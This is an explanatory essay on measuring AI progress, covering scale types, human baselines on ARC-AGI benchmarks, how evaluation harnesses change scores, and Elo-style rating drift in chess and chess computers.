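# Measuring AI Progress Against Several Changing Reference Levels

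## What a chart of AI progress compares

A chart of AI progress plots some measure of AI systems' performance against time, usually their release dates, with a line through the points to show the trend. People use such charts to claim that one model is better than another, that AI systems have overtaken people at a task, that progress has sped up, or that the newest model is twice as good as the last. Some of these claims require more from the measurements than others, so a chart can justify ranking one model above another without justifying the claim that it is twice as good.

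Anyone charting AI progress chooses which quantity to measure, which reference level to compare it with, and how to space the y-axis. A reference level is a performance used for comparison, such as that of a median adult, an expert or a past model, or a record.

### The quantity, the reference and the spacing

Most charts plot scores on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the share of tasks that a system solves. AI developers strongly influence which benchmarks the public sees. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes a shift from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight results on selected benchmarks.

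Benchmarks also become less useful as AI systems improve. The 2025 essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how AI systems soon score near the maximum on a new test, someone writes a harder one, and the new scores are not comparable with the old. A chart of speech-recognition scores might have helped someone in 2013 guess the scores of 2015, but it would not have shown that reading-comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016. Two measures are designed to cover more years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, places tasks on a common scale based on how long they take people, and the Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model.

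A score of 73% means little without something to compare it with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares this problem to thermometry, where people built scales from familiar reference points such as freezing and boiling water. "Human level" is less stable than the boiling point of water because it depends on which people took the test. Even PISA and TIMSS, the large international school surveys, underrepresent the world's variation in education, and a claim of "human-level" AI based on such data can be inaccurate for that reason alone.

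The spacing of the y-axis can decide the shape of the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, for instance, takes the logarithm of METR's figures, which turns a steep upward curve into a nearly straight line. Whether this distorts the data or reveals it depends on the kind of scale.

### Three kinds of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its members debated for seven years without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale as useful as before. His scheme has three kinds of scale, not counting numbers used only as labels.

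| Scale | Changes that leave it intact | Temperature example | Claim it permits about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any order-preserving transformation | Cold, mild, hot | "B is better than A" |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Celsius, Fahrenheit | "Progress sped up" |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Kelvin | "B is twice as good as A" |

An order-preserving transformation keeps every ranking but may stretch or shrink the gaps. Stevens's example of an ordinal scale is the hardness of minerals. If the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4 became 1, 4, 9 and 16, the scale would still rank the minerals correctly. But such a change can reverse a comparison of averages. If model A scores 1 and 9 on two tests and model B scores 4 and 7, B has the higher average (5.5 against 5). Squaring all the scores gives A the higher average (41 against 32.5).

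On an interval scale, equal differences mean the same amount everywhere. A room that warms from 10 to 12 to 16 °C gains 2 degrees and then 4, or 3.6 and then 7.2 in Fahrenheit. The second gain is double the first on both scales, so the conclusion that the warming sped up doesn't depend on which one we use. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit, and in kelvin, which starts from absolute zero, they are 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

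Saying that one quantity is twice another requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Stevens pointed out that calendar dates form only an interval scale, while periods of time form a ratio scale because one period can be double another. He also held that logarithms can properly be used only with ratio scales. A doubling time therefore makes sense for minutes of work and for energy use, but not for a score whose zero was chosen for convenience.

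*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the scheme to AI. Leaderboard rank is ordinal, while training time, energy consumption and parameter count are ratio quantities. The paper's example of an interval scale is a "hypothetical" capability score from item response theory, a family of statistical models that jointly estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tasks.

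The type of a scale depends on what its numbers are meant to measure. A model that scores 40% on a benchmark has solved twice as many tasks as one that scores 20%, but if the scores are meant to measure skill at mathematics, they may only rank the two models. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (2026) explains the problem through task selection. A designer may have included many tasks of similar difficulty, so that ten points in one part of the range represent much less progress than ten points elsewhere. She concludes that most benchmark scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones, but cannot support claims about slopes or slowdowns. Vaintrob says she has no real background in benchmarking or statistics, though on this point she agrees with the older theory.

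Sometimes even the ranking of systems is unclear. In Vaintrob's example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems in tiers of difficulty, one system solves about 40% of the lower tiers and 20% of the top tier, while another solves 60% and 5%. Which system is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the top tier deserves. Perrier describes the obstacle more generally, saying that a single scale of capability might not exist when systems lead on some tasks and trail on others.

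Velleman and Wilkinson dispute Stevens's rules in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that people who apply his terms overlook early criticisms and several decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens was less strict than his reputation suggests. He granted that psychologists often average ordinal scores and learn something from it, and he asked for caution mainly in drawing conclusions. Taken that way, his scheme allows any calculation but shows which conclusions would change if someone had numbered the same facts differently.

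### One series of systems on three axes

An invented example makes the effect visible. Suppose that a developer releases one AI system a year, and that ability rises by one unit a year, from 0 to 4. All the systems take the same test, which has a difficulty of 2. The chance of success follows a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the test's difficulty. When the two are equal, the system solves half the tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) justifies a curve of this shape on the grounds that scores rise roughly in line with capability while a test is neither too easy nor too hard, and flatten smoothly towards 0% and 100% outside that range.

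Suppose also that each unit of ability doubles the length of task that a system can do, starting from one minute.

| Year | Ability | Test score | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 1 minute |
| 1 | 1 | 27% | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 4 | 88% | 16 minutes |

For the same five systems, the test scores form an S-curve, the abilities a straight line and the task lengths an exponential curve. Over the last two years, the score rose by 23 points and then 15, while the task length rose by 4 minutes and then 8, so someone looking only at scores may report a slowdown and someone looking at task lengths may report an acceleration.

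The example only assumes that the ability column is the true picture and that the other two columns distort it. Each ability a can be replaced by a strength of e^a, which gives the systems strengths of 1, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6 and the test a strength of 7.4. If a system's score is its strength divided by the sum of its strength and the test's, ability now grows exponentially. The test scores are exactly the same as before, so no test result could distinguish the two versions.

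Specialists disagree about how much this matters, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports both positions. Some researchers defend the logistic scale because its units can be interpreted in terms of odds. For example, one student's odds of answering a class of items correctly can be twice another's. Others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the estimated abilities gives an equally valid model. Both can be right, since a unit can have a clear meaning in odds of success without being a unit of ability. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) instead measures in bits, which have an absolute zero and can be added. It is therefore meaningful to speak of "twice as many bits", but whether that amounts to twice the intelligence remains an open question.

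Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the general problem measure-dependence. If a score grows as the tenth power of time, it grows faster and faster, while its logarithm grows more and more slowly. Ord also gives an example in which the choice of axis produces an apparent explosion. A system becomes steadily more reliable until it makes no mistakes. Its percentage of correct answers rises to 100%, while its average time between failures, a standard measure in engineering, rises to infinity on the same date.

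### Fixed and moving references

Some facts in the invented example hold on every axis, including the order of the systems and the crossing date, which is when AI systems first reach a given reference level. If AI ability rises smoothly between releases, while a group of novices stays at an ability of 0.5 and a group of practised workers stays at 2, the AI line reaches the novices after half a year and the workers after two years. The workers' level is 50% on the test and 4 minutes in task length, but the lines cross after two years on both axes. An order-preserving transformation applies to both the AI line and the reference, so it cannot change when they cross.

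This is a reason to draw several reference levels. A chart with only the practised workers shows a single date, when AI systems reached their level. Adding the novices shows that AI systems took a year and a half to get from the novices' level to the practised workers' level, and that duration does not depend on the choice of axis. Judging whether it is quick for the distance covered does require an interval scale.

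Experts also start at 2, like the practised workers, but improve by half a unit a year. When the AI systems reach 2 after two years, the experts are at 3. The lines meet only in year 4, at an ability of 4. The AI systems take twice as long to match the experts as they took to match the practised workers because the experts keep improving.

The arithmetic is short. If the AI systems start at *a* and gain *s* a year, and the reference starts at *r* and gains *m* a year, then

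gap after t years = (a − r) + (s − m) × t

The slope of the gap is the AI's slope minus the reference's slope. In the example that is 1 − 0.5, so the AI systems catch up by half a unit a year. When the reference starts ahead, the AI systems reach it after (r − a) / (s − m) years. If the two slopes are close, a small change in either one changes this number a lot. If the experts gained 0.75 a year, the AI systems would need 8 years to catch up. At 0.9 they would need 20 years, and at 1 they would never catch up.

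A chart of only the gap doesn't show which line caused a change. Suppose the experts stop improving after year 2 while the AI systems keep improving at the same pace. The gap then closes by one unit a year, twice as fast as before, and the lines cross earlier, in year 3.

Unlike a crossing date, the size of a gap depends on the axis. In units of ability, the AI systems' shortfall against the improving experts shrinks from the start, going from 2 to 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. In task length, the experts can do tasks of 4, 5.7, 8, 11.3 and 16 minutes, so the shortfall is 3, 3.7, 4, 3.3 and 0 minutes, and the systems appear to fall further behind for the first two years. A claim that AI is "closing the gap" with experts therefore needs a unit, even when everyone agrees on the data and the crossing date.

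### Real change and re-measurement

A reference level can move for two reasons that look identical on a chart. It can move because performance changed, as when people get better or worse, opponents improve, or somebody breaks a record. It can also move because researchers measured a group again and got a different number, even though the group's ability hadn't changed. They may have recruited different participants, paid them more, allowed more time or corrected the answer key.

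Suppose one team measures a group of people at 1.5 in year 1, and another team measures the same kind of group at 2.5 in year 3. If the people improved steadily in between, the reference is a rising line, and the AI systems from the example cross it at year 2. If the people did not change and the first team measured them badly, the reference was 2.5 all along. The AI systems then cross it at year 2.5, and anyone who used the earlier figure to announce the crossing at year 1.5 was a year too early. An old comparison therefore stays correct for its own date if the people changed, but must be replaced if the earlier measurement was wrong.

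If the group did not improve, joining the two measurements with a rising line adds a false improvement of half a unit a year, which then distorts every forecast of the gap. If the group did improve, a flat line at 2.5 puts the crossing half a year too late.

A new test can produce the same confusion. If researchers replace the test of difficulty 2 with one of difficulty 4, the practised workers drop from 50% to 12%, even though they haven't lost any skill. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* points out that a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group on the same tasks, is of little use once a harder benchmark replaces the old one. Researchers then have to test the people again or use tasks common to both versions to link the scores.

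Such links also let researchers separate the two kinds of movement. They can give the new group the old tasks under the old conditions, or bring back some of the original participants. If the new group gets the old result under the old procedure, the change in procedure explains the difference rather than the change in people. The same check applies to the AI line, because a developer may update a model without changing its name, and an evaluator may get a higher score from an unchanged model by giving it more time or better tools. Perrier notes that an instrument's reliability is usually tested by checking that it gives the same reading for an unchanged object, and that this is hard to do with systems that can shift internally in ways nobody directly observes.

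## Benchmark scores set against a human baseline

Many charts of AI progress draw the human score on a benchmark as a horizontal line and plot AI scores below it until they cross it. Showing several benchmarks on one chart requires converting their scores to a common scale. *Plotting Progress in AI* (Kiela, Thrush and colleagues, 2023) set the human score on every benchmark at 0 and the first AI score at −1. Its chart updated a 2021 figure that scientists and journals had often used to illustrate how quickly AI was advancing.

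### The chart with people at zero

The conversion is

position = (score − human) / (human − first score)

The first score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Suppose people score 90% and the best current system scores 80%. If the first score was 30%, the current system's position is −10/60, or −0.17. If the first score was 60%, the position is −10/30, or −0.33. The current system trails people by ten points in both cases, but it appears twice as far from the human baseline in the second case, only because the best system tested in the original paper was stronger.

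The first score also sets the slope, since one point of accuracy moves the curve by 1/60 in the first case and by 1/30 in the second. It doesn't affect the crossing date, because the curve reaches zero when the AI score equals the human score. An error in the human score matters more because it changes both the slope and the crossing date.

Researchers changed how they test AI models during the period on the chart. After OpenAI's language model GPT-3, they began to test models with few or no worked examples, whereas earlier systems had usually trained on each benchmark's own data. Kiela and colleagues give this change and harder benchmarks as reasons why the newer curves are slightly less steep. The gentler slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress slowed.

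The chart better supports the claim that AI systems were quickly saturating the benchmarks, meaning that the best systems scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, saturated within a year, and its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, lasted an even shorter time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models why this happens. In its model, a question separates systems best when its difficulty is close to the ability of the strongest ones. As systems improve, the easy questions stop separating them, and only a few of the hardest questions still do. Questions that have leaked into training data also lose their value.

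### Accuracy and the rate of errors

Image recognition was an early case of benchmark scores levelling off near their maximum. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, reached 91% in 2021 and rose only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

The blogger Sarah Constantin (2017) claimed that image recognition was improving more slowly, based on shrinking gains in accuracy, but then withdrew the claim. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink near that limit no matter how fast the systems improve. She switched to the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount every time the error rate halves.

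| Accuracy | Error rate | −log₁₀(error rate) | Log-odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| 97.5% | 2.5% | 1.60 | 3.66 |

The second gain in accuracy is half the first (2.5 points after 5), which looks like a sharp slowdown. On Constantin's axis, both gains are 0.30 and progress is steady. The last column uses the logistic curve from the previous section, where ability rises with the logarithm of successes divided by failures. The gains on that scale are 0.75 and 0.72, a very slight slowdown.

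Constantin plotted six more image benchmarks this way. All of them showed improvement, except possibly MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Some of the curves were clearly straight, and ImageNet's looked straight as well. Her axis suits people who have to correct a system's mistakes, because each halving of the errors halves their work. But each halving doesn't necessarily require the same improvement in skill.

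Some slowdowns remain on a logarithmic scale. In 2022, the error rate on ImageNet fell from 9% to 8.9%, which on that scale is less than a fiftieth of the distance covered by halving it, so the curve was nearly flat on both the linear and logarithmic scales. Errors in the test can produce such a plateau. If one image in fifty has the wrong label, a system that recognises every image correctly still has an error rate of 2%, and the curve levels off there on either scale.

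### Which people the baseline describes

Many different numbers can be presented as the human score on the ARC-AGI benchmarks. François Chollet introduced the first of these benchmarks in 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge.

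Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 at the outset and scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) later tested ordinary volunteers on the public puzzles. On the evaluation set, they averaged 47.8% with one attempt per puzzle, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three. For 98.8% of the puzzles, at least one volunteer found the solution within three attempts. Some volunteers dropped out, so the three-attempt average ranges from 55.9% to 68.9% depending on how the researchers filled in the missing results.

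In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76% on a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% with far more computing power. Both scores are above the human average in *H-ARC* and below the scores of the two original testers. The comparison is loose because the sets of puzzles differ, but someone could have cited real human scores to claim either that AI had passed human level or that it hadn't.

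ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles, and this time its creators ran their own large human study. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report results in *ARC-AGI-2* from 407 participants, who received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. On this basis, the benchmark's leaderboard lists a "human panel" at 100%.

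Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* gives an average human score of 60%. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports a lower figure for the semi-private set, which the leaderboard uses to rank AI systems. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those puzzles solved it.

| Human figure for ARC-AGI-2 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Final puzzles that at least two people solved |
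| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids |
| 62% | The same for all candidate puzzles, including rejected ones |
| 60% | Average human score according to Epoch AI |
| 53% or lower | Average on the semi-private set, as the LessWrong post estimates it |

A panel can reach 100% without any member coming close. If ten people each solve half of the puzzles, independently of one another, the chance that at least two of them solve a given puzzle is 99%. An AI system's score is more like one member's score, so comparing it with the whole panel's score makes the system look weaker than comparing it with a typical member's.

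The two-solver rule also lets some very hard puzzles through by luck. If only one person in nine can solve a puzzle, a random group of nine will contain two or more solvers about 26% of the time. The LessWrong post raises this problem and another with the opposite effect. Because sessions had a fixed length and each solution paid $5, participants earned most by skipping hard puzzles, so the average may understate what they could have done with more patience.

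The post treats 53% as the human baseline and counts GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that scored 52.9%, among the systems that reached it. It later adds Google's Gemini Deep Think, whose score of 85% is well above every average in the table but below the panel's.

On tests of specialist knowledge, the reference group has to be specialists. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, dated April 2026, puts domain experts at about 70%, a figure it takes from Epoch AI, and the best models at 85–88%. The models therefore make 40% to 50% as many errors as the experts. They would still be ahead if a new study found that experts score 80%, but the estimated date when models passed experts would change, because a model that scored 75% would be above the first expert figure and below the second.

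### ARC-AGI-3 and its built-in human reference

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, makes human performance part of the score, whereas most benchmarks show the human baseline separately. The benchmark consists of 135 small games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment. Each game has several levels, and a system's score depends on how many actions it takes to complete them. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so thinking does not add to the total.

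The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the original scoring formula. If *h* is the human reference for a level and *a* is the number of actions the system took,

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with level 1 weighted 1, level 2 weighted 2, and so on. In a game with five levels, a system that completes all but the last can therefore get at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

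The foundation squares the ratio to penalise systems that find the solution by trying everything. A system that needs twice as many actions as the human reference gets 25%, and one that needs four times as many gets 6%. Squaring also changes the shape of a trend. If a system completes every level and halves its actions each year, from four times the human number to twice and then to the same number, its score rises from 6% to 25% to 100%. Without the square, it would rise from 25% to 50% to 100%.

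To set the human reference, the foundation invited members of the public to a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, seeing it for the first time. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of them completed all its levels. At first, the reference for each level was the second-lowest number of actions a participant needed to complete it.

On April 14, 2026, the foundation changed the reference for each level from the second-best result to the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. It also changed the maximum level score to 1.15. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, a blind early choice could put the lowest number of actions out of reach, so the second-best result partly reflected luck. And a player who easily beat the reference on every level but one could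 not score 100%, because the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one.

Suppose that five people complete a level in 10, 14, 20, 26 and 40 actions, and an AI system needs 28. The system scores 25% against the old reference of 14 actions and 51% against the new reference of 20, although neither its performance nor the people's has changed. A system that fails to complete the level scores zero under both rules, so the revision had little effect in the spring of 2026, when AI systems failed almost every level. ARC Prize puts the net increase at half a percentage point.

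The best score at launch went from 0.37% in the March version of the paper to 0.50% in the April revision, and first place went from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had been third with 0.25%. The new reference raises some level scores more than others, so it can reverse the ranking of two systems that did well on different levels. The difference of 0.13 points is negligible on a scale of 100, but it has a large effect on growth factors. A later score of 62.7% is 169 times the first figure and 125 times the second.

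The revision did not change the reference on the hardest levels. According to ARC Prize's scoring documentation, when the number of players is even, the reference is the upper of the two middle results. If only two or three people finish a level, the old and new rules therefore both pick the second-best result. In five of the 25 public games, no more than three people reached the end.

With the higher maximum, a player can reach 100% without matching the human median on every level. A player who earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game needs only 0.70 on the last, and can take about 20% more actions there than the human median. ARC Prize still describes 100% as matching the median on every level, which was guaranteed only while the maximum was 1.

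The median is also limited to people who completed the level. Players completed the whole game in 145 of the 342 recorded attempts at the public games, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from these records that the average tester would score 48%. The public games are easier, so the average on the private games is probably lower. *momom2's Shortform*, a forum post, had already complained that the benchmark paper defines human performance as 100% without reporting an average. That is a fair objection to the headline "Humans 100%, AI below 1%", which compares the games that at least two people could finish with the average efficiency of one system. Even with the average tester at an estimated 48%, though, the gap at launch was very large.

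### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what the model can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives models from all developers the same minimal interface. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier parts instead of leaving them out.

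OpenAI had described the problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in reporting the higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the same conclusion.

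| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the benchmark is saturated. All six settings score within about three points of one another, and a better model could score only slightly higher. With the Standard harness, scores on the same games still differ by up to 45 points between settings. Saturation therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the questions.

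A comparison between models has to use the same harness for each. After Astra's release, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW traces the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and admits that its own launch coverage had made it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about 55 points above Sol. The other 37 points in the popular comparison come from the change of harness.

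The case for the Provider Adapter is stronger when models are compared with people, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and a model that loses its reasoning after every action is at a disadvantage. With this harness and the maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize replies that a future general AI should also manage under the minimal conditions, and it now publishes both results.

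Tests before the launch gave good reason to be wary of harnesses in general. Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness that researchers had built around a few known games, and 0% without it. It scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. Such a harness contains people's knowledge of particular games. Preserved reasoning and condensed history are general features that any developer can use through OpenAI's interface, so a score obtained with them is better evidence of what the model can do on an unfamiliar game.

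Whether Astra has reached human level on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the harness and the human baseline. It has passed the median finisher with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness it scores 62.7%, which is well short of a full score but above OpenAI's estimate of 48% for the average tester, who also played the easier games.

### How well researchers measure people

The ARC-AGI studies are large by the standards of the field. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, takes its human references from several benchmarks. One of them, AI GameStore, recruited 106 people through the online platform Prolific. Another, Baby Vision, tested 16 adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree. *VISTA* gives the human reference for Baby Vision as 92.3%, calculated from the group's results on two types of puzzle. Results from 16 graduates cannot establish a score for adults in general to a tenth of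 a percentage point.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found such problems throughout AI evaluation. Researchers often recruited small groups of whoever was available, gave people and models different questions, and reported no margin of error. Even ARC-AGI-3, with 486 participants, has only about ten per game. If five out of ten people solve a game, the true share of solvers in the population could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. Averages over many games are more reliable, but they don't remove any bias from who came to the test centre or how hard they tried. The foundation excluded some sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. This is reasonable if the aim is to learn what people can do, but it raises the measured human level.

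Better reporting would at least make these choices visible. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. It also asks for the resources available to participants and any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there is no human baseline, it asks developers to explain why and offer another point of comparison.

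*From Human-Level AI Tales* defends using people as a reference, and proposes replacing single baselines with scales normed on the whole world population. People have some idea of what other people can do, which helps policymakers and the public understand a score, and judging which tasks AI could take over requires a comparison with human workers. Even a rough baseline can serve these purposes. In 2023, Stanford HAI reported that the best system at answering questions about images scored 84.3%, against a human baseline of about 80%. Without the baseline, a reader might have assumed that the system was still far from matching people.

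The human baseline needs to be more precise when AI scores are close to it. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best system scored 0.5%, so no plausible error in the human figure could have changed the conclusion that humans scored higher. When the scores are close, an error of a few points can change which one is higher. The effect on the estimated date when AI reaches the baseline also depends on how fast AI scores are rising. If they rise by 5 points a year, a ten-point error in the baseline moves that date by two years. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026. Had it risen steadily, the same error would have moved the date by about a month.

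## Ratings earned against opponents who also improve

Unlike a benchmark's questions, which stay the same until somebody replaces them, opponents in a game learn, retire and are replaced by stronger players, so a rating earned against them has a moving reference. The best-known rating of this kind comes from Arpad Elo, a physicist who began revising the United States Chess Federation's system in 1959. FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted his system in 1970, and websites that rank chatbots now use much the same mathematics.

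### What a rating gap means

In its usual modern form, the formula is

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A player rated 100 points above their opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, calls the number assigned to any level of skill arbitrary. He kept 2000 as the reference point because players were used to it. His ratings form an interval scale, in the terms of Stevens, whom he cites, so a player rated 2000 is not twice as good as one rated 1000.

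The Bradley-Terry model makes the same predictions with a ratio scale. It gives each player a strength s:

expected score of A = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The two formulas agree if s = 10^(R/400). A 100-point lead then means 1.78 times the strength, a 120-point lead about twice, and a 400-point lead ten times. By Elo's calculation, an expert rated 2000 has 316 times the strength of a novice rated 1000, and a world champion rated 2700 has 17,780 times the novice's. The strength scale has a true zero, because a player with no strength loses every game. "Twice as strong" means having twice the odds against every opponent, where the odds are the points a player scores for each point the opponent scores. Item response theory uses the same mathematics, with test questions in place of opponents.

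Such ratios apply only within one game under fixed rules. If A wins 60% of single games against B, with no draws, A leads by 70 points, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If only the results of nine-game matches count, A wins 73% of the matches and leads by 176 points, or odds of 2.75 to 1. The lead grows without either player improving, because luck decides a long match less often than a single game. For the same reason, a 400-point lead in chess and a 400-point lead in a card game don't represent the same advantage in skill.

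The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Elo first used the normal distribution and later accepted the logistic curve in the formula above. At a gap of 100 points the two give almost the same expected score, but at 600 points the normal curve gives odds of 58 to 1 and the logistic curve about 32 to 1. Elo worked out how to test which fits better, but even at a gap of 400 points, a match of 100 games would be too short, because the two predictions differ by about 1.2 game points and chance typically shifts the result by 2.7. The scale is therefore least certain at large gaps, the ones people quote when a program is far ahead of every human player.

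### Drift in human ratings

After each game or tournament, a player's rating changes:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K determines how much recent results count. If both players have the same K, one gains exactly what the other loses. When all players improve by the same amount, nobody's rating changes.

Newcomers can still shift the whole scale up or down. Suppose a new player is as strong as a 1500 player but enters the list at 1300. An established 1500 player is expected to score 76% against someone rated 1300, but will score about 50% against this newcomer. With K at 20, the established player loses about five points a game. The established player is now underrated despite being no weaker, and so takes points from the next opponent.

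The statistician Jeff Sonas believes this happened to FIDE's whole list. His *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024) reports that every January from 2010 the list had between 20,000 and 21,000 players rated 2200 or higher, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously. He finds it hard to believe that almost none of these players became masters. The count alone doesn't prove that ratings drifted, since many of the newcomers may have been casual players.

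Sonas has firmer evidence that the rating gaps were too wide. In five years of rated games, players with a 200-point lead scored 68%. The formula predicts 76% for that lead, and 68% for a lead of about 130 points. Players rated 1000 scored 19% against players rated 1400, although the formula predicts 8%. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in actual performance were only about 60% as large as the differences in ratings.

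In March 2024, FIDE therefore adopted his proposal to raise the ratings of players below 2000:

new rating = old rating + 0.4 × (2000 − old rating)

Between February and March, a player rated 1000 moved to 1400 and one rated 1500 moved to 1700, although nobody played better. A chess program evenly matched with 1500-rated players in February was therefore evenly matched with 1700-rated players in March. A chart with a fixed "club player" line at 1600 would have shown the program overtaking club players.

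Ratings also depend on the choice of opponents. FIDE's rules treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400. With a K-factor of 10, a grandmaster therefore gained almost a point for beating an amateur rated 800 points lower, when the full gap would have earned a tenth of a point. According to ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, FIDE ended this treatment for the 69 players rated above 2650.

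### Chess computers on the human scale

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, published ratings of chess computers from 1984 to 2023. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers, counting each combination of program and hardware as a separate computer. The top rating rose by 1,942 points between 1984 and 2020, an average of 54 points a year.

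Games between computers cannot show how computers compare with people. If two groups never play each other, adding 500 points to every rating in one group doesn't contradict any result. SSDF explained in a question-and-answer document from about 1995 that its members had therefore also played several hundred games between computers and people in serious tournaments, and had used the results to set the level of its rating list. This tied the computers' ratings to those of Swedish players. American ratings were about 150 points higher for the same strength, so at the list's average rate of improvement, computers would have reached 2000 on the American scale almost three years earlier than on the Swedish one.

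The computers' ratings repeatedly turned out to be too high. Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* lists six reductions from 1985 to 1989, of 3 to 70 points each, totaling about 180. In 2000, SSDF lowered all the computers' ratings by another 100 points because the top ones were too high compared with people's. The wiki dates this change to the list of 4 August. If ratings rise by 54 points a year, a 100-point cut delays the date when computers reach any given human level by almost two years.

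Combining ratings from before and after such a cut makes progress look slower than it was. SSDF's answers from about 1995 list the program Genius 3.0 at 2440. A later table of the list's yearly leaders has no rating above 2306 for 1995, apparently because it restates the old ratings on the lowered scale.

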